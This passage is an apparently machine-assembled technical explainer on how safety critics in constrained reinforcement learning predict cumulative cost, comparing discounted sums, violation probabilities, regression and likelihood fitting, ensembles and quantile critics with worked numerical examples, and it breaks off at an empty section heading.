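# How safety critics in reinforcement learning model cumulative cost

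## What a safety critic predicts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward. Reward alone can leave out harm along the way. For example, a walking robot rewarded for distance may fall often and still score well. Safe reinforcement learning therefore adds a second number at each step, the cost, which is usually 1 when the agent breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise.

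A safety critic is a learned function that takes a state and an action and predicts the cost that will follow, or the chance of a violation. Developers can train one by regression on the discounted sum of later costs. They can also fit the probability of a violation at each step and use it to compute the longer-run probability, or predict whether any policy could still avoid a violation. These methods are hard to compare because papers use the same terms ("risk", "probability of failure") for numbers that differ by a factor of two or more.

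Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, treat sepsis care as a problem of this kind. The state is the patient's measurements, and the action is a dose of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward tracks the patient's health. The safety constraints are that oxygen saturation should stay at or above 92% and urine output at or above 0.5 mL per kilogram per hour. The constraints get a separate signal because a treatment policy could do well on the overall health score while leaving one of these measurements below its threshold for hours.

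### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c, a discount factor γ and a budget d. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later steps by multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.99, a violation 50 steps away has a weight of 0.605, and one 500 steps away has a weight of less than 0.007.

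The discounted sum of costs from a state onward is the cost return. *SGPC* (2026) gives the usual definition of the critic as the expected cost return after action a in state s, when the agent follows policy π from then on:

A safety critic predicts the expected discounted sum of costs starting from state s with action a:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ c(s_0, a_0) + γ c(s_1, a_1) + γ² c(s_2, a_2) + … ],

with s_0 = s and a_0 = a, where c is the cost at each step and γ is the discount factor.

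The CMDP asks for the policy with the highest expected reward return among those whose expected cost return is at most d.

Q_c is defined for a particular policy, because the same action in the same state is more dangerous if a riskier policy chooses the actions that follow. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) faced this problem when choosing training data in *Learning to be Safe*. If the data include actions from the random policy used at the start of training, a cautious action can look unsafe because risky actions came after it. They therefore trained their critic on the behaviour of a policy that the critic was already restraining.

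Papers also differ on whether to discount cost. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts reward but sums undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps. A cost budget from one paper therefore cannot be used unchanged in another paper's method.

The constraint limits expected cost, so it does not guarantee that every run stays under d (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *SteinGate* (2026) adds that a policy can meet the constraint by offsetting rare catastrophic failures against many safe runs. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) set a limit of 10% dangerous actions in Car-Goal, a simulated driving task with obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method, ended training with an average rate of 9.8%, but 47 of 100 test episodes with the final policy exceeded the limit.

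### Penalising the policy and blocking actions

One use of the critic is to penalise the policy during training. Ma and colleagues train the policy to minimise, apart from a term that encourages exploration,

−Q(s, a) + λ (Q_c(s, a) − d),

where Q is the ordinary critic for reward and λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price per unit of predicted cost. The price adjusts as training goes on. If the critic predicts 12 against a budget of 10, the gap of +2 pushes λ up and the policy pays more for every unit of cost; if it predicts 8, λ falls. The budget d drops out of the policy's own gradient, since it does not depend on the policy. At a given λ, then, what steers the policy is how predicted cost changes from one action to another, and the absolute level of the prediction matters through its effect on λ.

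The other use is to block individual actions. Srinivasan and colleagues set an action's probability to zero when the critic's prediction for it exceeds a threshold ε, then rescale the probabilities of the remaining actions. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) applies a similar check with a critic trained to overestimate the danger. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) instead compares costs with a budget d. It adds the discounted cost so far to γ^t times a pessimistic prediction of the cost that will follow if a known backup policy takes over after the action. While the total is below d, the agent follows the policy it is learning; otherwise the backup policy acts. Suppose d = 1, γ = 0.99, and the discounted cost after 30 steps is 0.6. The agent can keep following the policy it is learning if the predicted cost is below 0.4 / 0.99^30, or about 0.54.

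A blocking rule compares the critic's output with a fixed threshold, so the two must be in the same units. A threshold of 0.6 can allow or block the same action, depending on which measure of risk the critic predicts.

### Four quantities under one name

The *hazard* is the probability of a violation at the next step. If the first violation ends the episode, this probability is conditional on no violation having occurred yet. A robot that falls on 2 of every 100 steps it begins upright has a hazard of 0.02. *Exposure* is the number of recorded steps on which a violation could have occurred. A log of 150 such steps with 3 falls has an exposure of 150 and gives an estimated hazard of 3/150, or 0.02. The *survival probability* is the chance of completing a given number of steps without a violation. If the hazard is 0.02 at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 50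 steps without a violation is 0.98^50, or about 0.364.

In that case, the hazard is h = 0.02 at each of n = 50 independent steps, and γ = 0.99, with the first step undiscounted. Four different numbers describe the future danger.

| Quantity | Formula for constant h | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of violations | n h | 1.00 |
| Discounted expected number of violations | h (1 − γ^n) / (1 − γ) | 0.790 |
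| Probability of at least one violation | 1 − (1 − h)^n | 0.636 |
| Discounted probability of the first violation | h (1 − (γ(1 − h))^n) / (1 − γ(1 − h)) | 0.523 |

The expected number of violations counts every violation equally. Discounting lowers it to 0.790 because later violations count less. The probability of at least one violation doesn't count repeats, so it can never exceed the expected number. The discounted probability of the first violation also leaves out repeats, but gives less weight to a first violation that comes later. It is the sum over all steps t of γ^t times the probability that the first violation occurs at step t. A blocking threshold of 0.6 would allow the action only if the critic predicts the last of these four quantities.

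Discounting a probability gives the probability of a different event. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) uses the equivalence between discounting and a horizon drawn from a geometric distribution. If the episode stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, here 1%, then 0.523 is the probability that a violation occurs within the 50 steps and before the random stop.

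The order of the four values can differ from that in the table. For example, if a violation is certain at step 50 and impossible at every other step, the probability of at least one violation is 1 and the discounted expected number is 0.611. If the first violation ends the episode, repeats are impossible, so the four quantities take only two distinct values, 0.636 without discounting and 0.523 with it.

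These measures differ much more when violations are concentrated in a few runs. Suppose that one run in 50 violates the constraint at all 50 steps and the other 49 have no violations. The expected number of violations is still 1.00, and the discounted number is still 0.790. But the probability of at least one violation falls from 0.636 to 0.02, and the discounted probability of the first violation also falls to 0.02. A critic that predicts expected counts gives the same output at the start of an episode in both cases, though an operator would probably want to respond to them very differently.

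In published work, a critic's label often doesn't match its formula. Srinivasan and colleagues treat failure states as the end of the episode and say their critic estimates the "true probability" of failure, but their formula discounts that probability, so in the worked case it would return 0.523 where the true probability is 0.636. *MESA* (2021) writes the "discounted future probability" of a violation as a discounted sum of costs, which gives 0.790 in the same case. However, its training target contains a factor that removes everything after a violation, so training pushes the critic toward 0.523. *SCPO* (2023) defines its critic as the probability of an unsafe trajectory, then multiplies the reward by it and explains that a value of 0 marks an action that always violates the constraint. That explanation fits the probability of a safe trajectory, not an unsafe one. These mismatches need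 not harm the algorithms, because researchers tune the thresholds by experiment, but readers have to check the training target to learn what a given critic predicts.

### Fitting a critic and checking it

*Squared-error regression* fits a function by minimizing the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. The best single prediction is therefore the mean. For four runs with cost returns of 0, 0, 0 and 4, predicting the mean, 1, gives a total squared error of 12, while predicting 0 gives 16. Regression therefore suits a critic that estimates expected cost return, even when, as here, no run produces the predicted value.

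*Likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the recorded data. Suppose a log of 50 steps contains one violation, at a known step. A model with hazard 0.02 assigns that record a probability of 0.02 × 0.98^49, or 0.0074. A model with hazard 0.10 assigns it 0.0006, about thirteen times less, so 0.02 is the better fit by likelihood. The calculation includes the 49 uneventful steps as well as the violation, so it accounts for exposure.

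*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed values. A critic that assigns 0.1 to each of 200 state-action pairs is calibrated at that level if a violation follows in 20 of them, and far too optimistic if one follows in 50. Calibration can only be meaningfully checked against the quantity the critic was meant to predict. In the worked case, a critic that returns exactly 0.523 is perfectly calibrated for the discounted first violation, but it would seem to underestimate if compared with the share of runs that contain a violation, which is 0.636.

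### From a frequency limit to a budget

Operators rarely think in discounted sums. They are more likely to ask that no more than, say, 10% of actions be dangerous. Ma and colleagues convert such a limit in an appendix. Let d_rate be the permitted frequency and N the number of steps in an episode. If violations occur uniformly, each step contributes d_rate on average, and the discounted total is d_rate (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(N−1)), so that

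d = d_rate (1 − γ^N) / (1 − γ).

Their experiments used d_rate = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. With N = 1,000, γ^N is about 0.00004, so they drop it and get d = 0.1/0.01 = 10. This shortcut is accurate only for long episodes. For a limit of 2% over 50 steps, the full formula gives 0.790, which matches the discounted expected number in the table. The shortcut gives 2.0, which would permit two and a half times as much cost. The budget also depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.999, the 10% limit over 1,000 steps becomes 63.2.

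Ma and colleagues state the uniformity assumption explicitly. It matters because a discounted budget, measured from the start of the episode, weights early violations far more heavily than late ones. Take an episode with exactly 100 violations in 1,000 steps, right at the 10% limit. If all of them fall in the first 100 steps, the discounted sum is 63.4, more than six times the budget. If they all fall in the last 100, the sum is only 0.0075.

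### From a budget to a probability

In other applications, the whole episode must be safe with high probability. For example, a drone might be required to hit nothing on 90% of its flights. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list this joint chance constraint alongside the cumulative one and call it quite challenging to solve directly. A common workaround is to limit the expected number of violations instead, since the probability of at least one violation is never higher than that number. Keeping the expected number below 0.1 therefore keeps the probability below 0.1. When hazards are small and independent, the two values are close. At h = 0.002 over 50 steps, the expected number is 0.100 and the probability is 0.095. When violations are clustered, the limit can be much stricter than necessary, as in the earlier example where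 the expected number was 1.00 and the probability was 0.02.

On this account the cumulative constraint is stricter than the probabilistic one, yet *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a more lenient form of the probabilistic constraint. Both can be right, because "cumulative" may refer to a sum or an average. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* uses the average over steps of the probability of being safe, and notes that keeping this average above 1 − δ is necessary for safety but not sufficient. In the worked case, the average is 0.98, but the chance of a wholly safe run is 0.364. To get a guarantee from an average, one has to divide the permitted probability of being unsafe by the number of steps.

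Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this and work out what discounting adds. Number the steps 0 to T, and let δ be the permitted probability of any violation. They charge 1 − δ/(T+1) for each unsafe state, credit δ/(T+1) for each safe one, and require the expected discounted total to be at most zero. A policy that meets this requirement satisfies

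P(no violation) ≥ 1 − δ − ε(γ), where ε(γ) ≤ δ T (1 − γ) / (2 γ^T).

The proof starts from the fact that the probability of any violation is at most the expected number of violations. That number is at most γ^(−T) times its discounted version, because every step has a weight of at least γ^T, and the constraint limits the discounted version. When γ = 1, the gap ε is zero, a case that Mestres and colleagues credit to earlier work by Paternain and colleagues. A related lemma from Yan and colleagues states that, for any risk level, a discounted limit implies the chance constraint if the discount factor is high enough and the horizon is short enough. Unlike this lemma, the formula from Mestres and colleagues gives the size of the gap.

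The gap grows quickly with the horizon. For 50 steps, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, it is exactly 0.029, so the policy is safe with probability at least 0.871 instead of 0.9. The guaranteed probability falls to zero at about 360 steps. The humanoid robot in the paper's experiments ran episodes of 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 decisions a second. For episodes that long, γ = 0.99 would guarantee nothing, while γ = 0.999 would still cap the probability of a violation at 0.130. Tightening the constraint removes the gap at any γ, but the discounted budget then becomes δγ^T, which is about 0.000004 for 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99.

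The implication holds in only one direction, since a policy can be safe with probability 0.9 and still fail the cumulative constraint. Mestres and colleagues still used the cumulative form in their experiments. The direct version, which scores a whole episode as safe or unsafe, tended to stall learning. They suggest this may be because such a sparse signal provides little information for training. They also found that a discount factor below 1 worked better in practice than γ = 1, the value for which the guarantee is exact.

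## Regressing the discounted sum of costs

The standard way to train a safety critic is to treat cost as a second reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms already fit a function to the discounted sum of future rewards, and the same procedure can fit one to the discounted sum of future costs. Zhang and Guo (2025) build their critic this way in *Safety Modulation* and describe cost and reward as parallel feedback from the environment. The method is popular partly because it is convenient, but there are also good arguments for it.

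### The case for regression

Regression estimates the expected cost return, which is the quantity the CMDP limits, so developers can compare a well-fitted critic's output directly with the budget once they have converted any episode limit into a discounted one. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) makes this conversion for every method in its comparison that reuses old data. In its navigation tasks, with episodes of 400 steps and γ = 0.975, an episode limit of 10 becomes a discounted limit of 1.0.

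The expected total is the sum of the expected costs at each step, even if the costs are not independent, for example because one violation makes the next more likely. Regression can therefore recover the mean without modeling how violations cluster, whether they are spread out or concentrated in a few runs.

Graded costs need no special treatment, because a critic can fit their mean as easily as the mean of zeros and ones. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) lets cost be any non-negative number, so that it can reflect the force of a collision or the distance to a hazard. Choosing the numbers is harder. When Li and colleagues gave collisions a higher cost than traffic violations in a driving simulator, the vehicle learned to leave the road instead of learning to avoid the collision. Any critic trained on those costs would reproduce this fault, because it comes from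 the chosen costs.

Finally, regression can use replayed data. A replay buffer stores past steps, each with its state, action, cost and next state. The critic's training target needs only one such step and the action the current policy would take next, so steps recorded under an old policy remain usable. In their loss, Srinivasan and colleagues instead use the next action from the recorded data, which helps explain why old data made their critic too pessimistic. Reuse matters most where data are hard to collect. In the navigation tasks of Li and colleagues, methods that discard old data stayed within the cost limit but earned much lower returns than methods that replay it.

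### One update, step by step

Suppose a walking robot took action a in state s, incurred no cost and reached state s′. With γ = 0.99, one update of the critic goes as follows.

1. The training program draws this step from the replay buffer, usually together with a few hundred others.
2. The present policy picks an action a′ for state s′.
3. A delayed copy of the critic, called the target network, predicts the cost return from s′ and a′. Say it predicts 0.80.
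4. The program adds the recorded cost to the discounted prediction: 0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792. This is the target.
5. The critic's own prediction for s and a is, say, 0.60. The error is 0.192, and its square is 0.037.
6. The program adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error. If the critic were a lookup table with a learning rate of 0.1, its entry would rise from 0.60 to 0.619. In a neural network, the same adjustment also changes the predictions for other states.
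7. The target network moves a small part of the way toward the updated critic. Li and colleagues use 0.5% per update.

If the robot had fallen on this step, the cost would be 1 and the target 1.792.

This is bootstrapping, because most of the target is itself a prediction. The program doesn't have to wait for the episode to end, and it can combine steps from many different runs. But an error in the 0.80 carries over almost entirely to the 0.792, which is one way critics become miscalibrated. Information about a violation also spreads slowly. In a lookup table, a fall 50 steps after s can affect the entry for s only after a chain of updates through the states in between.

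Step 2 differs from Q-learning, the best-known method for reward, which assumes that the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value. Zhang and Guo point out that this assumption makes no sense for a cost critic, since the agent doesn't choose its actions to maximise cost. Assuming the lowest-cost action would not work either, because the critic would then predict the cost of the safest possible behaviour, which may be far below the cost of the policy in use.

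### Additive and stopping targets

The target in the example has the form c + γQ(s′, a′). This *additive* target counts every violation, including those after the first. Some critics instead use a *stopping* target, c + γ(1 − c)Q(s′, a′), for costs of 0 or 1. When a violation occurs, the factor 1 − c is zero, so the target excludes all later costs. If the robot falls and the target network predicts 0.80 from the next state on, the additive target is 1.792 and the stopping target is 1.

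A critic trained on the additive target learns the discounted expected number of violations. With the stopping target, it learns the discounted probability of the first violation. For a constant hazard h in a task with no fixed end, the additive critic settles at

Q = h / (1 − γ),

and the stopping critic satisfies Q = h + (1 − h)γQ, which gives

Q = h / (1 − γ + γh).

The additive value is therefore 1 + γh/(1 − γ) times the stopping value. At γ = 0.99 that factor is 1 + 99h.

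| Hazard per step | Additive target | Stopping target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.091 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 0.671 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.917 |

The choice between an additive and a stopping critic hardly matters when violations are rare. But at a hazard of 0.02, their values differ by a factor of three. The additive value can reach 100 and the stopping value cannot exceed 1, so a budget of 10 suits only the additive critic. A risk threshold between 0 and 1 suits the stopping critic.

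The two targets are equal when a violation ends the episode, because the cost return after the end is zero under either one. *MESA* assumes that violations end episodes, so in its experiments the discounted sum in its definition and the stopping factor, 1 − c, in its loss describe the same quantity. If the loss is used on a task that continues after a violation, the critic will ignore repeat violations. The stopping target also fails with graded costs. If a collision has a cost of 10, the factor is −9, and future danger lowers the target. Replacing the factor with a separate marker for the end of the episode avoids this.

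Whether to end an episode at the first violation depends on whether repeated violations add harm. A robot arm that bumps a person twice has done more harm than one that does so once, and the additive target reflects that. In other tasks, repeated violations only prolong one mistake. When Li and colleagues let driving episodes continue after an unsafe event, cars that had left the road often stayed off it until time ran out. Early in training, the replay buffer filled with uninformative unsafe steps, which hurt learning, so the team went back to ending the episode at the first unsafe event.

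### From SQRL to SMPO

Three early designs treat safety as avoiding a single catastrophic event. SQRL, by Srinivasan and colleagues, has two phases. The robot first practises where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator, and learns a policy and a stopping critic by squared error. It then learns a new task while the critic restrains its actions. The critic's discount factor limits how far back from a failure blame can spread. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a five-fingered hand, SQRL had substantially fewer safety incidents than the comparison methods and learned faster.

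*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* keeps the probability of failure as the quantity to predict and adds a term that pushes the prediction upward. *MESA* addresses the shortage of failures to learn from. It trains a critic on logs from many versions of an environment, such as robots with different worn or disabled joints, to prepare it to adapt quickly to a new version using a dataset 10 to 100 times smaller. The logs consist largely of violations, so the critic starts out pessimistic. *MESA* presents this as an advantage, because the agent is cautious at first and the pessimism fades as data from the new task arrive. Across five simulated tasks, the method cut violations by up to half while maintaining task performance.

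Zhang and Guo move back to the additive target and a cumulative budget. Their method, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far, C, plus the critic's prediction, Q:

f = b^d / (b^d − 1) × (1 − b^(C + Q − d)).

With the illustrative values b = 3 and d = 25, the weight stays close to 1 until the total comes near the budget, and until then the policy keeps nearly all of its reward. The weight then drops sharply, to 0.67 at a total of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. The critic must therefore be accurate near the budget. If the true total is 26 and the critic predicts 24, the weight is 0.67 and the policy earns a reward for an action that should have brought a penalty.

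Two features of SMPO push the prediction down. The loss adds a penalty λQ² to the squared error to prevent overestimation. For a fixed target y, this shrinks the best prediction to y/(1 + λ), and the shrinkage compounds because each prediction feeds into the next target. With a constant cost c per step, the critic settles at c/(1 − γ + λ) instead of c/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 a λ of only 0.01 halves the predicted cost return. These values come from algebra for a simple case, not from measuring the trained critic. SMPO also clips the prediction to the range from 0 to d before computing the weight. At the start of an episode, when C is zero, even a predicted cost of 100 against a budget of 25 gives a weight of 0, so the action earns nothing but incurs no penalty. Zhang and Guo accept this to leave room for exploration, and they report better overall results than several established methods.

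Other researchers worry more about underestimated costs. The policy is trained to reduce predicted cost, so it comes to favor actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, and bootstrapping then carries those low values into later targets. The usual corrections still use regression but raise the estimate.

### Raising predictions for unfamiliar actions

The correction in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* penalises low predicted costs for the policy's new actions, which the data barely cover. Bethell and colleagues argue that this raises predictions too uniformly, so that safe and dangerous actions both receive high predicted costs and the predictions no longer indicate how to change the policy to reduce its cost. Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises predictions mainly where they are uncertain.

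To measure uncertainty, they compute how strongly a prediction depends on each of the critic's parameters and compare this with how well a batch of training data pins those parameters down. The result, u, is large when a small change in the fit could move the prediction a lot. The push has a weight of log(1 + u), doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. A familiar action with u = 0.1 and a low cost gets a weight of about 0.10, and an unfamiliar, costly one with u = 4 gets 3.2. A separate refinement step takes the most uncertain cases and pulls their predictions toward a distance-weighted average of costs from similar, more certain ones. (The loss as printed has the sign of the push reversed, and minimising it literally would lower the predicted cost of unfamiliar actions. The description here follows the paper's explanation.)

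Bethell and colleagues' main results are about 40% fewer safety violations and about 83% less error in the cost gradient. The cost gradient is the slope of the predicted cost, which the policy uses to determine where danger increases. In CarGoal2, a driving task with 20 hazards, the mean squared error of this slope was 0.58 for an ordinary safety critic, 1.95 for the conservative one and 0.10 for theirs. The 83% is the drop from 0.58 to 0.10, and they report it for this task only. The conservative critic's error was more than three times the ordinary critic's, which supports their complaint about uniform pessimism.

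The 40% figure comes from CarButton1, where the agent must press the correct button and avoid hazards, and it compares the new method with an agent that has no safety mechanism. Average cost fell from 9.50 to 6.02, or 37%. The ordinary critic reached 5.96 on the same task and the conservative one 5.57, so both did slightly better on cost. On the two button tasks, the new critic's advantage was in reward and in finishing the task.

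| Task and critic | Reward in training | Cost in training | Cost in deployment | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1, ordinary | 5.12 | 5.96 | 0.00 | 50% |
| CarButton1, conservative | 5.48 | 5.57 | 7.90 | 70% |
| CarButton1, Uncertain Safety Critic | 6.38 | 6.02 | 15.90 | 100% |
| CarButton2, ordinary | 2.48 | 4.04 | 0.00 | 0% |
| CarButton2, conservative | 6.45 | 6.49 | 14.10 | 80% |
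| CarButton2, Uncertain Safety Critic | 7.69 | 6.32 | 13.60 | 100% |

The budget in both tasks was 5.0. With the ordinary critic, the final policy incurred no cost in CarButton2 because it did almost nothing. The Uncertain Safety Critic removed that excess caution, but its deployment costs were around three times the budget. Each deployment figure comes from ten runs with a very wide spread (15.90 ± 28.40 in CarButton1), so the ranking on cost could easily change. The gap in task success between the two critics is harder to attribute to chance.

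### Taking the highest of several predictions

A second correction is to train several critics from different random starting points and use the highest predicted cost. The critics tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so this adds a safety margin that grows with their disagreement.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) uses the highest prediction from several critics to restrain an agent whose parameters are fixed. In-context reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can later adapt to a new one from the record of its recent episodes, without further training. The shield subtracts an action's highest predicted cost from the remaining budget. If the result is negative, it reduces the action's probability by a factor that falls exponentially with the shortfall. Suppose three critics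 predict costs of 2.9, 3.3 and 4.2, and the remaining budget is 3.5. The average prediction, 3.47, is within the budget, so the shield would not reduce the action's probability if it used the average. The highest prediction exceeds the budget by 0.7, so the shield multiplies the action's weight by e^(−0.7), or about half.

The paper also proves a bound on how much regression error can reduce this margin. After one step, the best available margin is at least the current margin minus two errors. The first is the amount by which the critic's prediction falls short of the actual cost of the step plus the predicted cost from there on. The second comes from predicting the next state. Overestimates don't count as errors, so a pessimistic critic suits the proof. These losses can accumulate: at 0.02 per step, the guarantee weakens by 4 units of cost over 200 steps, even if the agent always takes the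 action with the best margin.

Kwon and colleagues compared the shielded agent with a strong unshielded one on five benchmarks. After a short adaptation period, the shielded agent had equal or lower average cost in all five and higher return in four. In the fifth, its return and cost were both lower. When they varied the budget, most violations occurred at budgets near zero, where even a small cost exceeds the limit.

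The size of the safety margin depends partly on the number of critics, which is an arbitrary choice. If the critics' errors were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the highest of four predictions would exceed the true value by about 1.0σ on average, and the highest of ten by about 1.5σ. Adding critics would therefore make the agent more cautious without any new evidence of danger. But critics trained on the same data often share their errors, and if all of them underestimate a hazard, the highest prediction is still too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own training procedure may make the critics too similar in situations far from the data.

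Pessimism can also build up during training. CAL, one of the methods Li and colleagues used for comparison, combines conservative cost estimates with up to 20 rounds of updates per new step of data. Its developers had used that setting with dense cost signals. With sparse costs of 0 or 1, the same setting quickly made the policy too cautious to earn much reward, so Li and colleagues reduced the updates to one round per step.

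### Predicting quantiles

A policy that often causes a little damage can have the same mean cost as one that rarely causes a lot. A quantile critic also predicts the spread of cost returns, by outputting a series of values that each have a given share of runs expected to fall below them. Training still uses a bootstrapped target, but the loss weights underestimates and overestimates differently. For the 0.9 quantile, it penalizes an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where 10% of outcomes lie above it.

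Averaging all the quantiles estimates the mean. Averaging only the highest ones gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean cost over the worst share of runs. A critic that predicts CVaR would distinguish the two cases from the first section, which both average one violation per run of 50 steps. When violations are independent, the worst 10% of runs average 3.0 violations. When one run in 50 violates the constraint at every step and the rest have no violations, the worst 10% average 10.

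COX-Q, a method by Li and colleagues, combines quantiles with an ensemble. Five cost critics each predict 25 or 32 quantiles, depending on the task. COX-Q pools and sorts the predictions, and it can drop the lowest ones to counter underestimation. If the pool were 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5, dropping the two lowest values would raise the average from 1.2 to 1.5. Li and colleagues drop cost quantiles only in the Safe Velocity tasks, where simulated robots must stay below a speed limit. Test costs there fell quickly to nearly zero, and returns were high. In the navigation tasks, costs and goal rewards are rare, and dropping too many quantiles can hinder learning, so COX-Q keeps all of them and trains the policy on an upper estimate of CVaR.

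The navigation experiments compared the critics' estimates with recorded costs. COX-Q's average error approached zero during training, while the comparison methods remained too pessimistic or unstable. Early in training, however, COX-Q also underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded the cost limit in both training and tests. Quantiles alone did not prevent this underestimation, which Li and colleagues conclude is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse, more so than how the agent explores.

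COX-Q was evaluated in three driving scenarios, with 2,000 test episodes per trained policy in each. In the overtaking scenario, COX-Q had 99 collisions and a standard Lagrangian method had 194. A variant with the same kind of quantile critics but a different exploration rule had 97, but it also ran out of time in 887 episodes, while COX-Q never did. A low collision count can therefore reflect excessive caution rather than a good policy. Because COX-Q and the variant share a critic design, the comparison is better evidence about exploration than about critics. It also rests on a single training run per method. During training, CAL had fewer collisions and road departures than COX-Q in all three scenarios.

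*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a single quantile critic for cost and trains the policy against the average of the worst half of outcomes. The method adds random noise, the "Langevin" in its name, when it updates the reward critics. It doesn't add noise to the cost critic's updates, because doing so made training less stable when tested. The method adjusts the penalty λ using the costs of recent episodes instead of the critic's predictions. A critic that predicts too little cost can therefore still mislead the policy about particular actions, but it cannot directly keep the penalty too low.

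Keswani and colleagues prove that if the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles is δ, the error in CVaR over the worst share ε of runs is at most δ/√ε. This bound is about 1.4δ for the worst half of runs and 4.5δ for the worst 5%, so the guarantee is weaker for the rare disasters that motivate the method. In principle, developers could tighten the budget by this amount. Keswani and colleagues do not, partly because δ is unknown. They cite the low training loss as a sign that δ is small, but that loss compares the critic's predictions with targets built from those same predictions, so it can be low even when the predictions and targets are both wrong.

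In ten simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, the method had the lowest average cost in seven, counting one tie. In AntVelocity, which penalises a four-legged robot for moving too fast, it had both the lowest cost, 3.57, and the highest return. In CarCircle1, however, its cost was 8.87 and its return was 17.67, while a rival method had a return of 28.39 at a cost of 11.27, also well within the limit. In Swimmer, its return was 13.06, against 21.24 for a rival whose cost was 15.42. In both tasks the method used well under half of the permitted cost, and its return was almost 40% lower than the rival's. In PointCircle1, it had a higher cost than a standard Lagrangian method, 19.17 against 4.02, and a lower return, 46.74 against 69.57.

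## Fitting a per-step hazard by likelihood

A regression critic predicts total future cost as a single number. Developers can instead fit the hazard at each step and calculate longer-run quantities from it. The main argument for this approach is that the likelihood accounts for exposure without extra weighting, because it includes the uneventful steps. One fall in 10 steps is evidence of a much higher hazard per step than one fall in 1,000. An operator can also change the discount factor or horizon without retraining, as long as the model predicts hazards far enough ahead.

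The simplest per-step hazard, h(s, a), covers only the next step, and a network can learn it by supervised learning from single steps labelled safe or unsafe. Srinivasan and colleagues decided against this approach because a critic has to estimate the cumulative probability of failure, and they trained theirs by bootstrapping instead. A *lead-time hazard* h(k | s, a) avoids their objection because it also covers later steps. It is the probability of a violation at the k-th step from state s, given none before it, where step 1 is the one on which the agent takes action a. A network can take k as an extra input or have one output for each k. The probability of surviving the first n steps is then the product of the factors 1 − h(k | s, a) for k = 1 to n, which requires no bootstrapping.

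The choice between a next-step and a lead-time hazard affects which data are usable. A next-step hazard depends only on how the environment responds to one action, so steps recorded under an old policy remain valid, but predicting further ahead requires a model of later states. A lead-time hazard already accounts for those states, but it also reflects the later actions of the policy that produced the data. A hazard fitted to data from a reckless policy therefore overestimates the danger of a careful one, a problem that the bootstrapped target in regression largely avoids.

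### Counting violations

The simplest case is a log with K violations in n steps, where every step has the same hazard h and the steps are independent. The probability of that log is binomial:

P(K | n, h) = C(n, K) h^K (1 − h)^(n−K).

C(n, K), the number of ways to place K violations among n steps, doesn't depend on h, so it doesn't affect the fit. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the rest of the likelihood, −K log h − (n − K) log(1 − h), summed over all records. If the records share one hazard, setting the derivative to zero gives h as the total number of violations divided by the total number of steps.

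Suppose a robot makes three walks, recorded as (steps n, violations K): (10, 0), (40, 1) and (50, 1). The estimate is 2 violations over 100 steps, or h = 0.02. Averaging the three ratios 0, 0.025 and 0.02 would give 0.015, because the 10-step walk would count as much as the 50-step one. The 10-step walk is weak evidence of safety, since a robot with h = 0.02 gets through 10 steps without a violation 82% of the time.

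In most tasks, the state changes at every step and so does the hazard. Each step is then its own record with n = 1, and the loss becomes binary cross-entropy. The count version is useful when a log holds only totals, or when many steps share the same description. The total no longer follows a binomial distribution if the hazard varies a lot within a record or if violations cause further violations. The second case usually produces overdispersion.

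Squared error on single steps would also give 0.02 for the three walks, since both losses are smallest at the mean, but the two losses penalise wrong predictions differently. *MESA* fits its risk critic by squared error, which depends only on the size of the gap. If the true hazard is 0.01, predictions of 0.0001 and 0.0199 are therefore equally bad. Under the likelihood, predicting 0.0001 raises the expected loss about twelve times as much as predicting 0.0199. This suits rare violations, where a prediction too low by a factor of 100 is a much more serious mistake than one too high by a factor of two.

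### Recording only that a violation occurred

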